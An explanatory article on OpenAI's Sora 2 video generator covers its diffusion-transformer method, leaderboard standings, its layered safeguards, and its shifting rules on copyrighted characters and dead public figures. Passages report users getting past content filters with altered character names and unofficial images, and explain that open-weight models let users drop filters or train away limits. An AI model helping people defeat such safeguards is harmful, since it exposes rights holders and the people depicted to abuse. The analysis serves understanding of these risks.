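# OpenAI's Sora 2: its video quality, its loose restrictions at launch, and the risks of releasing video generators with few limits

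## What was Sora 2, and how does a model like it make a video?

Sora 2 was an AI model that generated video clips with sound from a text description, an image or another video. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 with Sora, a social app where people made and shared short clips, including ones of themselves and their friends. The app lasted just under seven months and the model just under twelve.

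The release is worth studying mainly because OpenAI changed its restrictions on what users could generate while the model stayed much the same, so we can compare what people did before and after. Some restrictions applied from the start, such as a ban on sexual content. But users could freely generate copyrighted characters for a few days, and they could generate dead public figures for longer, before OpenAI tightened the rules on both.

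The main dates are these:

- **15 February 2024:** OpenAI previewed the first Sora with sample clips and a technical report.
- **9 December 2024:** OpenAI opened the first Sora to paying adult users. Its clips were silent and ran to 20 seconds at most.
- **30 September 2025:** OpenAI released Sora 2 and the app, by invitation, in the United States and Canada.
- **6 October 2025:** OpenAI opened a developer interface (API), through which other companies' software could request videos from Sora 2.
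- **24 March 2026:** OpenAI announced the closure, which Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), linked to the computing power that Sora consumed.
- **26 April 2026:** OpenAI closed the app and the website.
- **24 September 2026:** OpenAI closed the developer interface.

### From noise to video

The best public account of the method is OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first Sora. It omits implementation details but outlines the method clearly enough to follow.

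Raw video is too large to work on directly. Ten seconds of high-definition footage at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures of about two million pixels each. With three colour values per pixel, that is nearly 1.9 billion numbers. So OpenAI first trained a compression network, which turns a video into a much smaller array of numbers with less detail in both space and time. The model generates new video entirely in this compressed form, and a matching network, the decoder, then turns the result into pixels.

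The model then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, described a patch as a little cuboid that covers a bit of the picture's width and height over a short stretch of time. Patches do the job that tokens (words or pieces of words) do in a language model. Because they are a standard unit, one network can train on vertical phone clips, widescreen film and still photographs, which it treats as single-frame videos.

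The network that does the generating is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and OpenAI trained it by a technique called diffusion. In training, a program takes the patches of a real video and mixes random noise into them. In simplified form:

*noisy patches* = *a* × *clean patches* + *b* × *noise*

For light noise, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0; for heavy noise, the values are reversed and almost nothing of the video is left. The transformer receives the noisy patches with a caption and estimates the clean ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called its weights, to reduce the error over a huge number of clips and noise levels. In the interview, Peebles described the network as predicting the noise instead. The two descriptions are compatible because, if you have the noisy patches and know *a* and *b*, you can calculate the clean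 patches from the noise or the noise from the clean patches.

To make a new video, the system starts with a grid of patches of pure noise, and the grid's size sets the dimensions of the clip. The transformer estimates the clean video, the system uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise, and the process repeats. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for the first Sora, describes this as taking "many steps". A single step would produce a blur, because the best single estimate from pure noise is roughly an average of all the videos that would fit the caption. Each small step settles some details, and the next estimate builds on them. Different starting noise also gives a different video, so the same prompt can produce a harmless clip on the first attempt and an objectionable one on the second. A developer who checks only the prompts will therefore miss some objectionable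 clips.

The transformer works on the whole clip at once. It uses a mechanism called attention, in which the calculation for each patch draws on all the other patches, early and late. Peebles contrasted this with earlier systems, whose picture quality could degrade as the clip went on. He also credited it for object permanence, meaning that a person who walks behind a wall comes out looking like the same person. OpenAI said the first Sora often managed this, but not always. In one demonstration, of a pirate battle inside a cup, the camera moved until the rim was out of the frame, and then the rim rose out of the waves, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*. The network had no programmed rules of geometry or physics, only patterns learned from its training footage, and OpenAI acknowledged that it got shattering glass wrong. Attention also requires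 a lot of computation. In the standard design, doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of pairs to compare, which is part of why video takes so much more computing than text.

The model learns to follow text prompts by training on captioned videos. Videos rarely come with detailed descriptions, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write one for every video in the training set. When a user typed a short prompt, a GPT language model expanded it into a similarly long, detailed caption for the transformer. The first Sora could also animate a user's picture, extend a user's clip forwards or backwards in time, or change the clip's style and setting. Once the noise is gone, the decoder turns the patches into frames.

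How much of this carried over to Sora 2 must be partly inferred, because OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) contains nothing on architecture. Peebles explained the team's work in terms of diffusion transformers, so Sora 2 was very probably one too. When the interviewers asked whether scale alone explained its improvement over the first Sora, he mentioned long research on "core generative modeling" but did not say what had come of it. OpenAI also has not explained how the model produced speech and sound effects in time with the picture. This was new for Sora, but Google's Veo 3 had offered audio since May, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on launch day.

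The training data is just as obscure. For the first Sora, OpenAI listed public material, mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, along with data from commercial partners and feedback from staff and testers. For Sora 2, it published one paragraph listing publicly available internet data and data from third parties, users and human trainers. OpenAI named no films or programmes and gave no quantities. This matters for the copyright dispute because a model that draws a well-known cartoon character from the name alone was almost certainly trained on pictures of that character.

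### The app

Most people encountered Sora 2 through the app. At launch the app was free, ran only on iPhones, and let users make shareable ten-second clips from prompts or photos, as PetaPixel reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025). Subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan could also use a higher-quality version, Sora 2 Pro, on the website.

The app opened to a feed of other people's generated videos, and users could remix any of them by generating a new version with something changed. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the feed favoured people the user followed and videos likely to inspire creations of their own, and users could adjust it by describing what they wanted in plain language. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. The early figures fit that aim, though they are the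 team's own and come from a period when the app was new and admitted people by invitation. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, told Sequoia Capital that nearly everyone who got into the app made a video on the first day, that people made one on about 70 percent of their return visits, and that 30 percent posted to the feed.

The cameo feature set Sora apart. A user made a short recording of their own face and voice, which also served to verify identity, and then chose who could generate videos with them in it. They could withdraw that permission later, and they could see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", as its *Creating with Sora safely* confirms. The team had not planned the app around them. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on the project, said he had doubted the idea would work at all. Then the team tried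 it internally, and soon their feed consisted entirely of videos of each other.

A cameo may be technically no different from a deepfake, which is generated or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. OpenAI described the underlying ability, inserting someone into a scene after the model has processed a video of them, as "very general", and wrote that it worked for any human, animal or object. The difference between an agreed cameo and an abusive deepfake was permission, and the rule requiring permission protected people only to the extent that it was enforced.

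### Where a developer can set limits

A developer can build safeguards, the measures that enforce a restriction, into the training data, the model, and the software around the model.

Before training the first Sora, OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from its datasets. This helps because a model tends to be bad at drawing things that are absent from its data. But a model can still combine harmless things it has seen into something forbidden, and removing every film that contains a gun or a kiss would leave a poor video generator. OpenAI's own testing showed that filtering the data wasn't enough. External testers weakened the first Sora's safeguards against sexual content by framing their requests as medical or science-fiction scenes, and OpenAI had to add more safeguards.

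Further training can also make the model itself less likely or less able to produce certain things. OpenAI mentioned protections "built into the model" for Sora 2 but did not describe them. To test its filters, the company generated clips with a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one without trained-in limits on its output, which suggests that the public version had some. Since the tests covered nudity and gore, the helpful-only version could presumably produce both.

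Most of the safeguards OpenAI described for Sora 2 were outside the model. Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, checked the prompt and could refuse it before any video was made. After generation, other classifiers examined frames from the video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. A separate AI model, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies, could also block the result. These checks had to be automated because of the volume, which Sahai put at almost seven million generations a day, or about eighty every second.

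The developer can also change filters quickly. Adding a character's name to a list of blocked words takes minutes, while retraining a large video model is slow and expensive. OpenAI changed its copyright rules within days, which it probably could not have done if it had needed to change the model.

For clips that passed the filters, OpenAI relied on provenance signals, which are marks or data that show where a file came from. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) lists a visible watermark, C2PA metadata (an industry-standard signed record of how a file was made), and internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

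All of the filtering depends on who runs the model. Sora 2 was a hosted model, which means it ran on OpenAI's computers, and users sent in a prompt and got back a finished file. OpenAI could therefore check each request on the way in and out, and keep a log of it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machine. The developer may include filters and watermarking code in the download, but these are separate software that users can leave out. Users can also train the model further, which can undo limits in the weights and teach it what the developer had filtered out of the training data. With an open-weight release, the developer therefore loses the filters entirely, and the other two kinds of safeguard work only against people who do not bother to remove them.

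A developer can also switch off a hosted model, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once people have copies. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models due for retirement, shows the removal of Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro from the developer interface after six months' notice, with no recommended replacement. OpenAI reserves the right to remove models faster where safety requires it.

OpenAI evidently still has the weights of Sora 2 and could let others use them. *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (The Information, October 2026) reported that the model might return. A Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), describes talks between OpenAI and a startup that Peebles co-founded after leading Sora. The startup would adapt the model and sell software or services based on it to film-makers. The two companies had not yet settled whether the startup would receive the weights.

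## How much better was Sora 2 than earlier models, and how does it compare now?

Sora 2 was far better than the first Sora and about as good as the best rival models of late 2025. But by September 2026, the month OpenAI switched it off, ten models ranked above it on one of the main public leaderboards.

### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI likened the first Sora to GPT-1, its 2018 language model, which worked just well enough to suggest that the approach had a future. It likened Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Sora 2 offered more accurate physics, greater realism, finer control and synchronised sound.

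OpenAI gave the most space to Sora 2's physics. Its examples were Olympic gymnastics routines, a backflip on a paddleboard that floats and stays rigid as a real one would, and a figure skater doing a triple axel with a cat on her head. The most informative example was a missed basketball shot. OpenAI called earlier models "overoptimistic" because they would bend reality to deliver what the prompt described, so the ball might jump to the hoop after a miss. In Sora 2, it rebounded off the backboard. OpenAI also said that when Sora 2 made a mistake, it often looked like one made by the person in the scene. Such mistakes are harder to recognize as AI-generated than a teleporting ball, because a gymnast's stumble looks like real footage of a bad landing.

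OpenAI wrote that Sora 2 could follow intricate instructions across several shots and keep the state of the scene consistent between them. One of its sample prompts was just "a guy does a backflip", while another, for a five-second shot of a dragon over a glacier, specified a 50mm lens, a named diffusion filter, the colour of the shadows and a list of sounds.

OpenAI picked these clips itself, gave no measurements and named no competitor. It also conceded that the model made "plenty of mistakes".

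Some of this was new only for OpenAI. Google's Veo 3 already had sound, and other models also produced high-quality pictures. Two days after Sora 2 came out, Kling AI (2025), a Chinese video company, announced that its week-old 2.5 Turbo model had overtaken Veo 3 to lead a public ranking for both text-to-video and image-to-video. OpenAI's claim about physics was more distinctive, and researchers have since tested it. The cameo feature probably had the least precedent.

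### How blind ratings work

There is no agreed measure of quality for generated video, so the field relies mostly on votes. A voter sees two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. Arena (formerly LMArena) and Artificial Analysis run the best-known of these contests.

Both convert the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. In the classic version, each result moves points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. The scores settle where they predict the votes well. If model A has score *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has score *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is:

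*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

Only the gaps between scores on the same site are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1080 on one site and 1367 on another may describe the same model, and here they describe very nearly the same one. Small gaps are also mostly noise. *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide on a vendor's blog, recommends treating models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied, which is sensible because the margin of error on a single score is often 10 or 15 points.

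A vote records only which clip somebody preferred, and a voter may well choose the prettier clip over one that follows the laws of physics more closely or could more easily pass for real footage. The result also depends on who votes. For clips with sound, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking, counts only votes from evaluators the company has vetted. Its ratings for silent clips also include votes from the general public up to the end of 2025.

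### Where Sora 2 ranked

It is unclear how Sora 2 ranked in its first weeks. Kling AI's announcement did not mention it, and on 2 October, two days after its release, ranking sites could not yet request clips from it automatically. By 12 December, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) ranked OpenAI models fourth and sixth out of 26, behind three from Google. The site published later rankings as Arena (2026). CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks benchmarks, identifies OpenAI's top two entries in March as Sora 2 Pro and the standard Sora 2. The scores in the other months are close enough to assume that the entries were the same two models throughout.

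| Arena ranking | Top score | Sora 2 Pro | Sora 2 | Predicted share of votes for Sora 2 Pro against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 1383 (Google) | 4th, 1356 | 6th, 1325 | 46% |
| 6 March 2026 | 1381 (Google) | 4th, 1367 | 9th, 1342 | 48% |
| 12 May 2026 | 1457 (ByteDance) | 4th, 1368 | 12th, 1339 | 37% |
| September 2026 | 1515 (Google) | 11th, 1367 | 18th, 1342 | 30% |

In March, Sora 2 Pro was 14 points behind the leader, well within the margin of error, and Arena gave its plausible rank as anywhere from first to eighth. CodeSOTA said Google's slight lead was due to Sora 2 lacking sound, but Sora 2 had sound.

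Sora 2 Pro's score then stayed the same while better models came out. It was still fourth in Arena's ranking of 12 May, but a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was now 89 points ahead. By September, Sora 2 Pro had fallen to eleventh.

The improvement over the first Sora was much larger than any of the differences among the leaders. OpenAI's third entry on the March list, presumably the first Sora, was in 34th place with 1071 points. The standard Sora 2 scored 271 points higher, which means voters would prefer it about 83 percent of the time. Some of that gap may reflect sound, but it is still a big step for models released less than ten months apart.

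Sora 2 did somewhat worse in Artificial Analysis' separate contest for clips with sound. In June 2026, the standard model, in a version that OpenAI released in December 2025, was ninth on the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1080 points. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse shared the lead with 1211. Sora 2 Pro was thirteenth with 1072, although it cost $30 per minute of video through the developer interface, compared with $6 for the standard model. On Arena, Pro was 25 points ahead of the standard model, which amounts to winning 54 percent of the time, so voters seem to have noticed very little improvement for the higher price. Pro was also slow. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it took an average of about seven and a half minutes to make a video, while Grok Imagine 1.0, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took less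 than two.

### Was the physics really better?

At least three research papers have tested Sora 2's physics against other models. It beat the open-weight models of the time in all of them, but their results differ on whether it beat Google's.

The result most favourable to OpenAI comes from *MMGR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning in generated images and video. It compared Sora 2 with Veo 3 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2 on two sets of prompts, one about physical concepts, such as solid objects colliding, and one about sports. Sora 2 succeeded on 76 percent of the physical concepts prompts and 64 percent of the sports prompts, compared with about 42 and 60 percent for Veo 3. The gap was widest for collisions between rigid bodies, where Sora 2 scored 100 percent and Veo 3 scored zero. Scores that extreme suggest a small number of clips in the category, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.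 In sports, the two tied on swimming at 83 percent. Every model struggled with ballet, where success ranged from 33 to 44 percent, presumably because it is hard to keep a fast-turning body anatomically possible.

*PhyDetEx* (2025) trained a model to detect physically implausible events in video, then ran it on clips from seven systems and counted the share it passed as plausible. Sora 2 scored clearly higher than the others, including the newer Veo 3.1. The paper also noted that the smallest open model it tested, a version of Wan 2.1, made worse-looking videos than larger models in the same family but wasn't obviously worse at physics. *MMGR* likewise concluded that physical plausibility and visual realism are separate qualities. A visually impressive demo is therefore weak evidence that a model handles physics well.

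Sora 2 has no lead in the third paper, *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026). Its method breaks each prompt into small questions about the objects (is there a glass?), the actions (does it fall?) and the physics (does it break as glass would?), and an AI model answers them by examining the video. The researchers generated the questions three times and averaged the scores:

| | Objects | Actions | Physics | Overall |
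|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Veo 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The differences between the two are smaller than the variation from one set of questions to the next. Both did far better than the open models in the test, Wan 2.1 and Nvidia's Cosmos. The table also shows that such models nearly always draw the right things, but those things behave wrongly in roughly three checks out of ten.

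The automated judge can be wrong. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68 for actions but only 0.48 for physics, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a general problem with physics benchmarks, because the AI models used as judges don't always recognize when a video breaks physical law. *PhyDetEx* has the same weakness.

A modest version of OpenAI's claim holds up. Sora 2 was one of the two best models for physics at the end of 2025, and possibly the best, but it made mistakes in a large share of demanding scenes. None of the three papers compared it with the first Sora, so they cannot show how much it improved.

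### The field in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 make longer clips than the Sora app's ten seconds at launch, and sound is no longer a distinguishing feature. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes 15-second clips, according to the company's 5 November announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), which also cut the price by 30 percent. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that users can revise a clip over several rounds of conversation and that people without a subscription can try some of the new features. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30 seconds of video in one pass.

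The ranking of the top video models changes almost monthly. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video top three in early September, its first week on the list, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By mid-November, IT之家 ranked it eighth, just behind Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had taken first place on both of Arena's video boards, according to *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on test DoNews published that month.

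Scores at the top are so close that price is often the clearer difference. In October, Artificial Analysis published these figures for turning a still image into a video with sound:

| Model | Elo score | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max | 1138 | $2.55 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1138 | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | 1127 | $12.00 |
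| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1067 | $15.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1028 | $24.00 |

The top five models are practically tied, but the most expensive of them costs 13 times as much as the cheapest. Sora 2 is not on this leaderboard. It was about level with Veo 3.1 in June's text-to-video ranking, so Veo 3.1's position here gives a rough idea of where Sora 2 might be.

These models still get physics wrong. DoNews gave the same prompts to Seedance 2.5, Vidu Q4 Preview, Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0, which Kling AI had fully released in mid-October. One prompt asked for a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging steel ball knocks out the ball at the far end of a row. Kling did best. Seedance's balls moved too slowly, Vidu's began to fly about after five seconds, and Wan got the motion wrong from the start. None of the four convincingly showed a woman winding spaghetti onto a fork. In Vidu's version, the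 noodles lay loose on the plate but were neatly coiled when she lifted them a moment later. One tester's handful of clips is no basis for ranking the models, but the 2025 benchmarks found the same kind of error, in which the right objects appear but behave wrongly.

MiniMax H3 matters most for the question of restrictions because its weights are available for download. In November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarised a ranking based on Artificial Analysis's scores and reported that an open-weight model had reached the top three for quality. It did not name the model, but H3 is the only plausible candidate. The claim is fair for image-to-video with sound, where H3 was nominally first in October, although the margin of error allowed for any place from first to sixth. It has less support for text-to-video, where Arena placed H3 eighth in September, 53 points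 behind the leader.

Even eighth place is a large improvement for an open-weight model. On Arena's March 2026 list, the best one was 26th, and voters would have preferred Sora 2 Pro to it about three times in four. In September, H3 scored 95 points higher than Sora 2 Pro, so voters would now choose H3 63 percent of the time. The improvement reflects one company's work more than a general advance in open models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 had 1159 points in November and a variant of it from the company Pika had 1124. The next model, from Lightricks, had 939.

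*实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (虎嗅网, 2026) tested MiniMax's H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which launched on the same day in July, and found neither clearly better. H3's pictures were more cinematic, but it skipped some of the requested shots. Seedance followed the camera instructions but muddled the layout of the room.

Restrictions can lower a model's benchmark score, which gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to block less. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, put H3 first for image-to-video in October with 71.5 points, ahead of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.4 and Seedance 2.5 with 64.6. But according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), some models, including Gemini Omni and Seedance, could not complete every task because of their rules on real people, content filters or length limits, and SuperCLUE scored each such task as zero.

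### Which improvement mattered for misuse?

No ranking or benchmark measures how much each of Sora 2's improvements added to the risk of harm, so this is a judgement. The better physics, which OpenAI was proudest of, probably added the least. A fake statement by a politician needs a convincing face, voice and room, but hardly any objects that bounce, float or break. Better physics removes some of the errors that give a fake away and helps with invented accidents and disasters, but many harmful clips would have been possible without it.

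Realism and sound mattered more, especially speech, because it lets a clip show people saying things they never said. But Veo 3 could already produce realistic talking fakes in October 2025, subject to Google's restrictions, and by December voters rated the two companies' best models almost equally. If OpenAI had released Sora 2 only through the developer interface, it would have been one more good video generator among several.

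Sora 2's app was free, unlike the first Sora, and a five-word prompt was enough to make a video. This changed who was making videos. At developer prices in June 2026, ten seconds of video cost $1 from Sora 2 and $4 from Veo 3.1. Those prices wouldn't stop a fraudster or a propagandist, but they might well stop a teenager who wants to make thirty joke videos of a classmate or a dead celebrity. So free access probably did more to increase careless and casual misuse than to help determined wrongdoers.

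The cameo and the feed were the product's most distinctive features. The cameo made it normal to generate videos of real people. The feed gave each video an audience, and the remix button let anyone who saw an objectionable clip make another like it without working out a prompt. People scrolling through Sora knew that everything in it was generated, so the risk of deception arose mainly when clips moved to other platforms, where viewers might not recognise them as generated. But harassment, mockery of the dead and the use of copyrighted characters hardly depend on deception, and the social app probably contributed more to these problems than any improvement in the model did.

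This weighting fits a hosted product in 2025, when the best models all ran on their developers' computers. Since the release of H3's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has been able to run a model that voters prefer to Sora 2 Pro. It comes without a feed, and users don't have to keep any filters.

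## Which restrictions were loose at launch, and how were they tightened?

On its first day, Sora 2 was permissive about copyrighted characters and dead public figures, and fairly strict about nearly everything else:

| Content | Rule on 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner objected |
| Dead public figures | Allowed |
| Living public figures | Blocked, except through their own cameo |
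| Other living people | Blocked, except through their own cameo |
| Uploaded photos of people | Restricted |
| Uploaded video | Restricted; no generating from an existing video |
| Music imitating living artists or existing works | Blocked |
| Sexual content and graphic violence | Blocked |

Most of the strict rules come from the safety documents that OpenAI published that day. At launch, Sora 2 could not extend or restyle a clip that a user supplied, although the first Sora could. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that users could turn a photo into a video only if the photo showed no people. The filters blocked more for users under 18. OpenAI also wrote that Sora 2's rules were tighter than those for its image generator, because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

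These documents barely mention copyright. The system card never uses the word, and its list of what outside testers probed, which runs from nudity to political persuasion, doesn't include copyrighted material. The launch-day safety statement covers copyright only in its section on audio, where OpenAI said it would block music that imitated living artists or existing works, and would honour takedown requests from creators who believed a video infringed their work. Users could still generate videos of characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants, and OpenAI didn't explain why it treated characters differently from music.

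OpenAI's position on dead people was even less clear. According to the system card, OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a cameo, with no stated exception for the dead. But Fortune (2025) reported that users had generated videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI later defended depictions of the dead on free-speech grounds, so it seems to have deliberately exempted them and left the exemption out of the system card.

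### Loose rules and weak enforcement

Some of the objectionable early videos broke no rule, while others broke rules that OpenAI failed to enforce. A company can tighten a loose rule by deciding to, but fixing weak enforcement requires building better safeguards.

MPR News (2025) reported an early video of SpongeBob preparing illegal drugs. Sora 2 could depict SpongeBob because OpenAI had chosen to allow characters unless their owners objected. By contrast, users who generated the actor Bryan Cranston without his agreement got past a ban on living public figures that had applied since launch. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* described a picture of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform. That picture may have involved both a permissive rule and a failed safeguard, because OpenAI allowed the character but had filters for extremist and hateful material.

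OpenAI decided to block characters whose owners had not agreed to their use, but enforcement soon failed in some cases. Creative Bloq reported that users were getting around the new controls with unofficial images and altered character names.

### A trial run with still images

OpenAI had tried an opt-out approach six months earlier, in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT and relaxed several rules at once. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, described a shift from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

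For example, the model had previously refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which Jang thought implied there was something offensive about being heavy. OpenAI also decided against a complete ban on hate symbols such as swastikas, because they have educational uses, and worked on detecting harmful uses instead. It kept stronger protections for minors. For public figures, it created a list that let anyone the model could depict opt out.

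Jang argued that staff at AI companies tend to ban too much because they can easily imagine someone using a meme generator to hurt people, but can't imagine all the jokes and ideas that a ban would prevent. She also thought that staff shouldn't decide what other people may create. She didn't consider it a failure if a policy needed changing, because that was the point of iterative deployment, which means releasing a system early and adjusting its limits based on how people use it. The Decoder also pointed to commercial pressure from competitors such as xAI, which restricted image generation less.

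I would trust this argument most when the person who enjoys the freedom also bears the burden. With an opt-out list, the user gets the picture, but the burden of objecting falls on someone else, who may never have heard of the list.

The new image generator also set off a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. This drew criticism, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) pointed out that copyright does not protect an animation style. When OpenAI released Sora 2, it switched from opt-out to opt-in for living public figures but applied opt-out to characters. Because copyright does protect characters, OpenAI's legal position was weaker there than it had been with the Ghibli pictures.

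### From opt-out to opt-in

OpenAI told studios and other owners about the policy only a few days before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Owners had to fill in a form. OpenAI would not accept a blanket request for everything a studio or artist owned, so owners had to list specific characters or flag particular videos. TheWrap judged that no company was equipped to do this.

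Disney opted out early anyway, according to a Reuters report cited in TechWorld BD's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Uses Copyrighted Content by Default* (2025). Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to do the same. Independent illustrators without agents were less likely to hear about the opt-out in time.

The app then filled with copyrighted characters. In one popular format, SpongeBob appeared in police bodycam footage of a traffic stop, where he swore at the officer and sped away. Other users made videos of Pikachu on a grill.

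On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised two changes in *Sora update #1*. The owners of characters would get finer control over their use, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". They could specify how people might use a character, or forbid its use altogether. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters.

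Altman's post was vaguer than the headlines about it. He did not say outright that Sora would block every character by default, and he gave no date beyond "soon". He also warned that Sora would let through some videos it shouldn't.

There was also little revenue to share. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from video, because people were generating far more than it had expected, often for very small audiences. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, published within days of the post, he said no advertising model could cover the cost of people making funny memes for three friends, so some users would have to pay for their videos.

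OpenAI tightened its filters quickly. Flora, a company that had added Sora 2 to its own product, wrote in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) that by 7 October the developer interface was rejecting copyrighted characters, copyrighted music, real people and any uploaded image with a human face. A day later, 404 Media reported that people using the app were struggling to generate anything without a violation error. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* said the period of loose restrictions had lasted one week.

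### Why OpenAI said it began loosely

Altman said OpenAI had discussed the question at length before launch but could learn more once people were using the product. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked him whether the Ghibli craze and the flood of Sora characters had vindicated the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things". Altman said no. He said OpenAI had talked to many owners beforehand and then found that they react very differently to video than to still images. He wasn't sure why, but he thought a video of someone feels more real and has a stronger emotional effect.

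OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, gave Bloomberg Law a similar account, describing a deliberate process in which the company consulted owners before and after the release. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get media coverage. Chang denied that the opt-out launch was a publicity stunt and said he would have run a stunt differently.

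I find this only partly convincing. OpenAI may well have been surprised by how much video people made and how strong the reaction was, but it can hardly have been surprised that owners objected. It was already a defendant in many copyright suits, had been through the Ghibli episode in the spring, and had designed a form for objections. Film studios had also recently sued other companies over image and video generators.

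The explanation also doesn't show why OpenAI needed an opt-out policy to learn. It could have started with characters whose owners agreed and watched what users did with them. Opt-out added a public demonstration of demand, which was useful in negotiations. Altman told Thompson that far more owners had contacted him to ask for their characters to be in Sora than to keep them out, though most wanted to set rules. He admitted that his sample was biased. OpenAI benefited from this sequence, but that doesn't prove the company planned it.

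He also predicted that within about a year, rightsholders would complain that OpenAI put their characters in too few videos, but the app closed before the year was up.

### Dead public figures

OpenAI took longer to change its position on depicting dead people. It adjusted Sora in mid-October after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, and said it would strengthen its safeguards for historical figures, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures, but it would now let their estates or other authorised representatives ask it to exclude those figures.

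OpenAI let dead people's likenesses be opted out of Sora 2, where they had previously had no protection, just after it had changed its policy for fictional characters from opt-out to something like opt-in. After October, fictional characters therefore had stronger default protection than real people who had died.

One reason to treat the dead differently from the living is that people often make films, jokes and school projects about historical figures, and a general permission requirement would let an heir veto any of them. But an opt-out rule mainly protects people whose estates are organised enough to monitor a new app and complain, and many dead people have no such estate.

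By 20 October, OpenAI had also joined the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the big talent agencies in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. MPR News compared the bill to a California law, signed the year before, that requires a performer's consent to use their digital replica. OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

### Why copyright owners rejected opt-out

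Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it and to make new works based on it, so anyone else needs permission first unless an exception applies. An opt-out system treats an owner's silence as permission, but that silence does not make an infringing video lawful.

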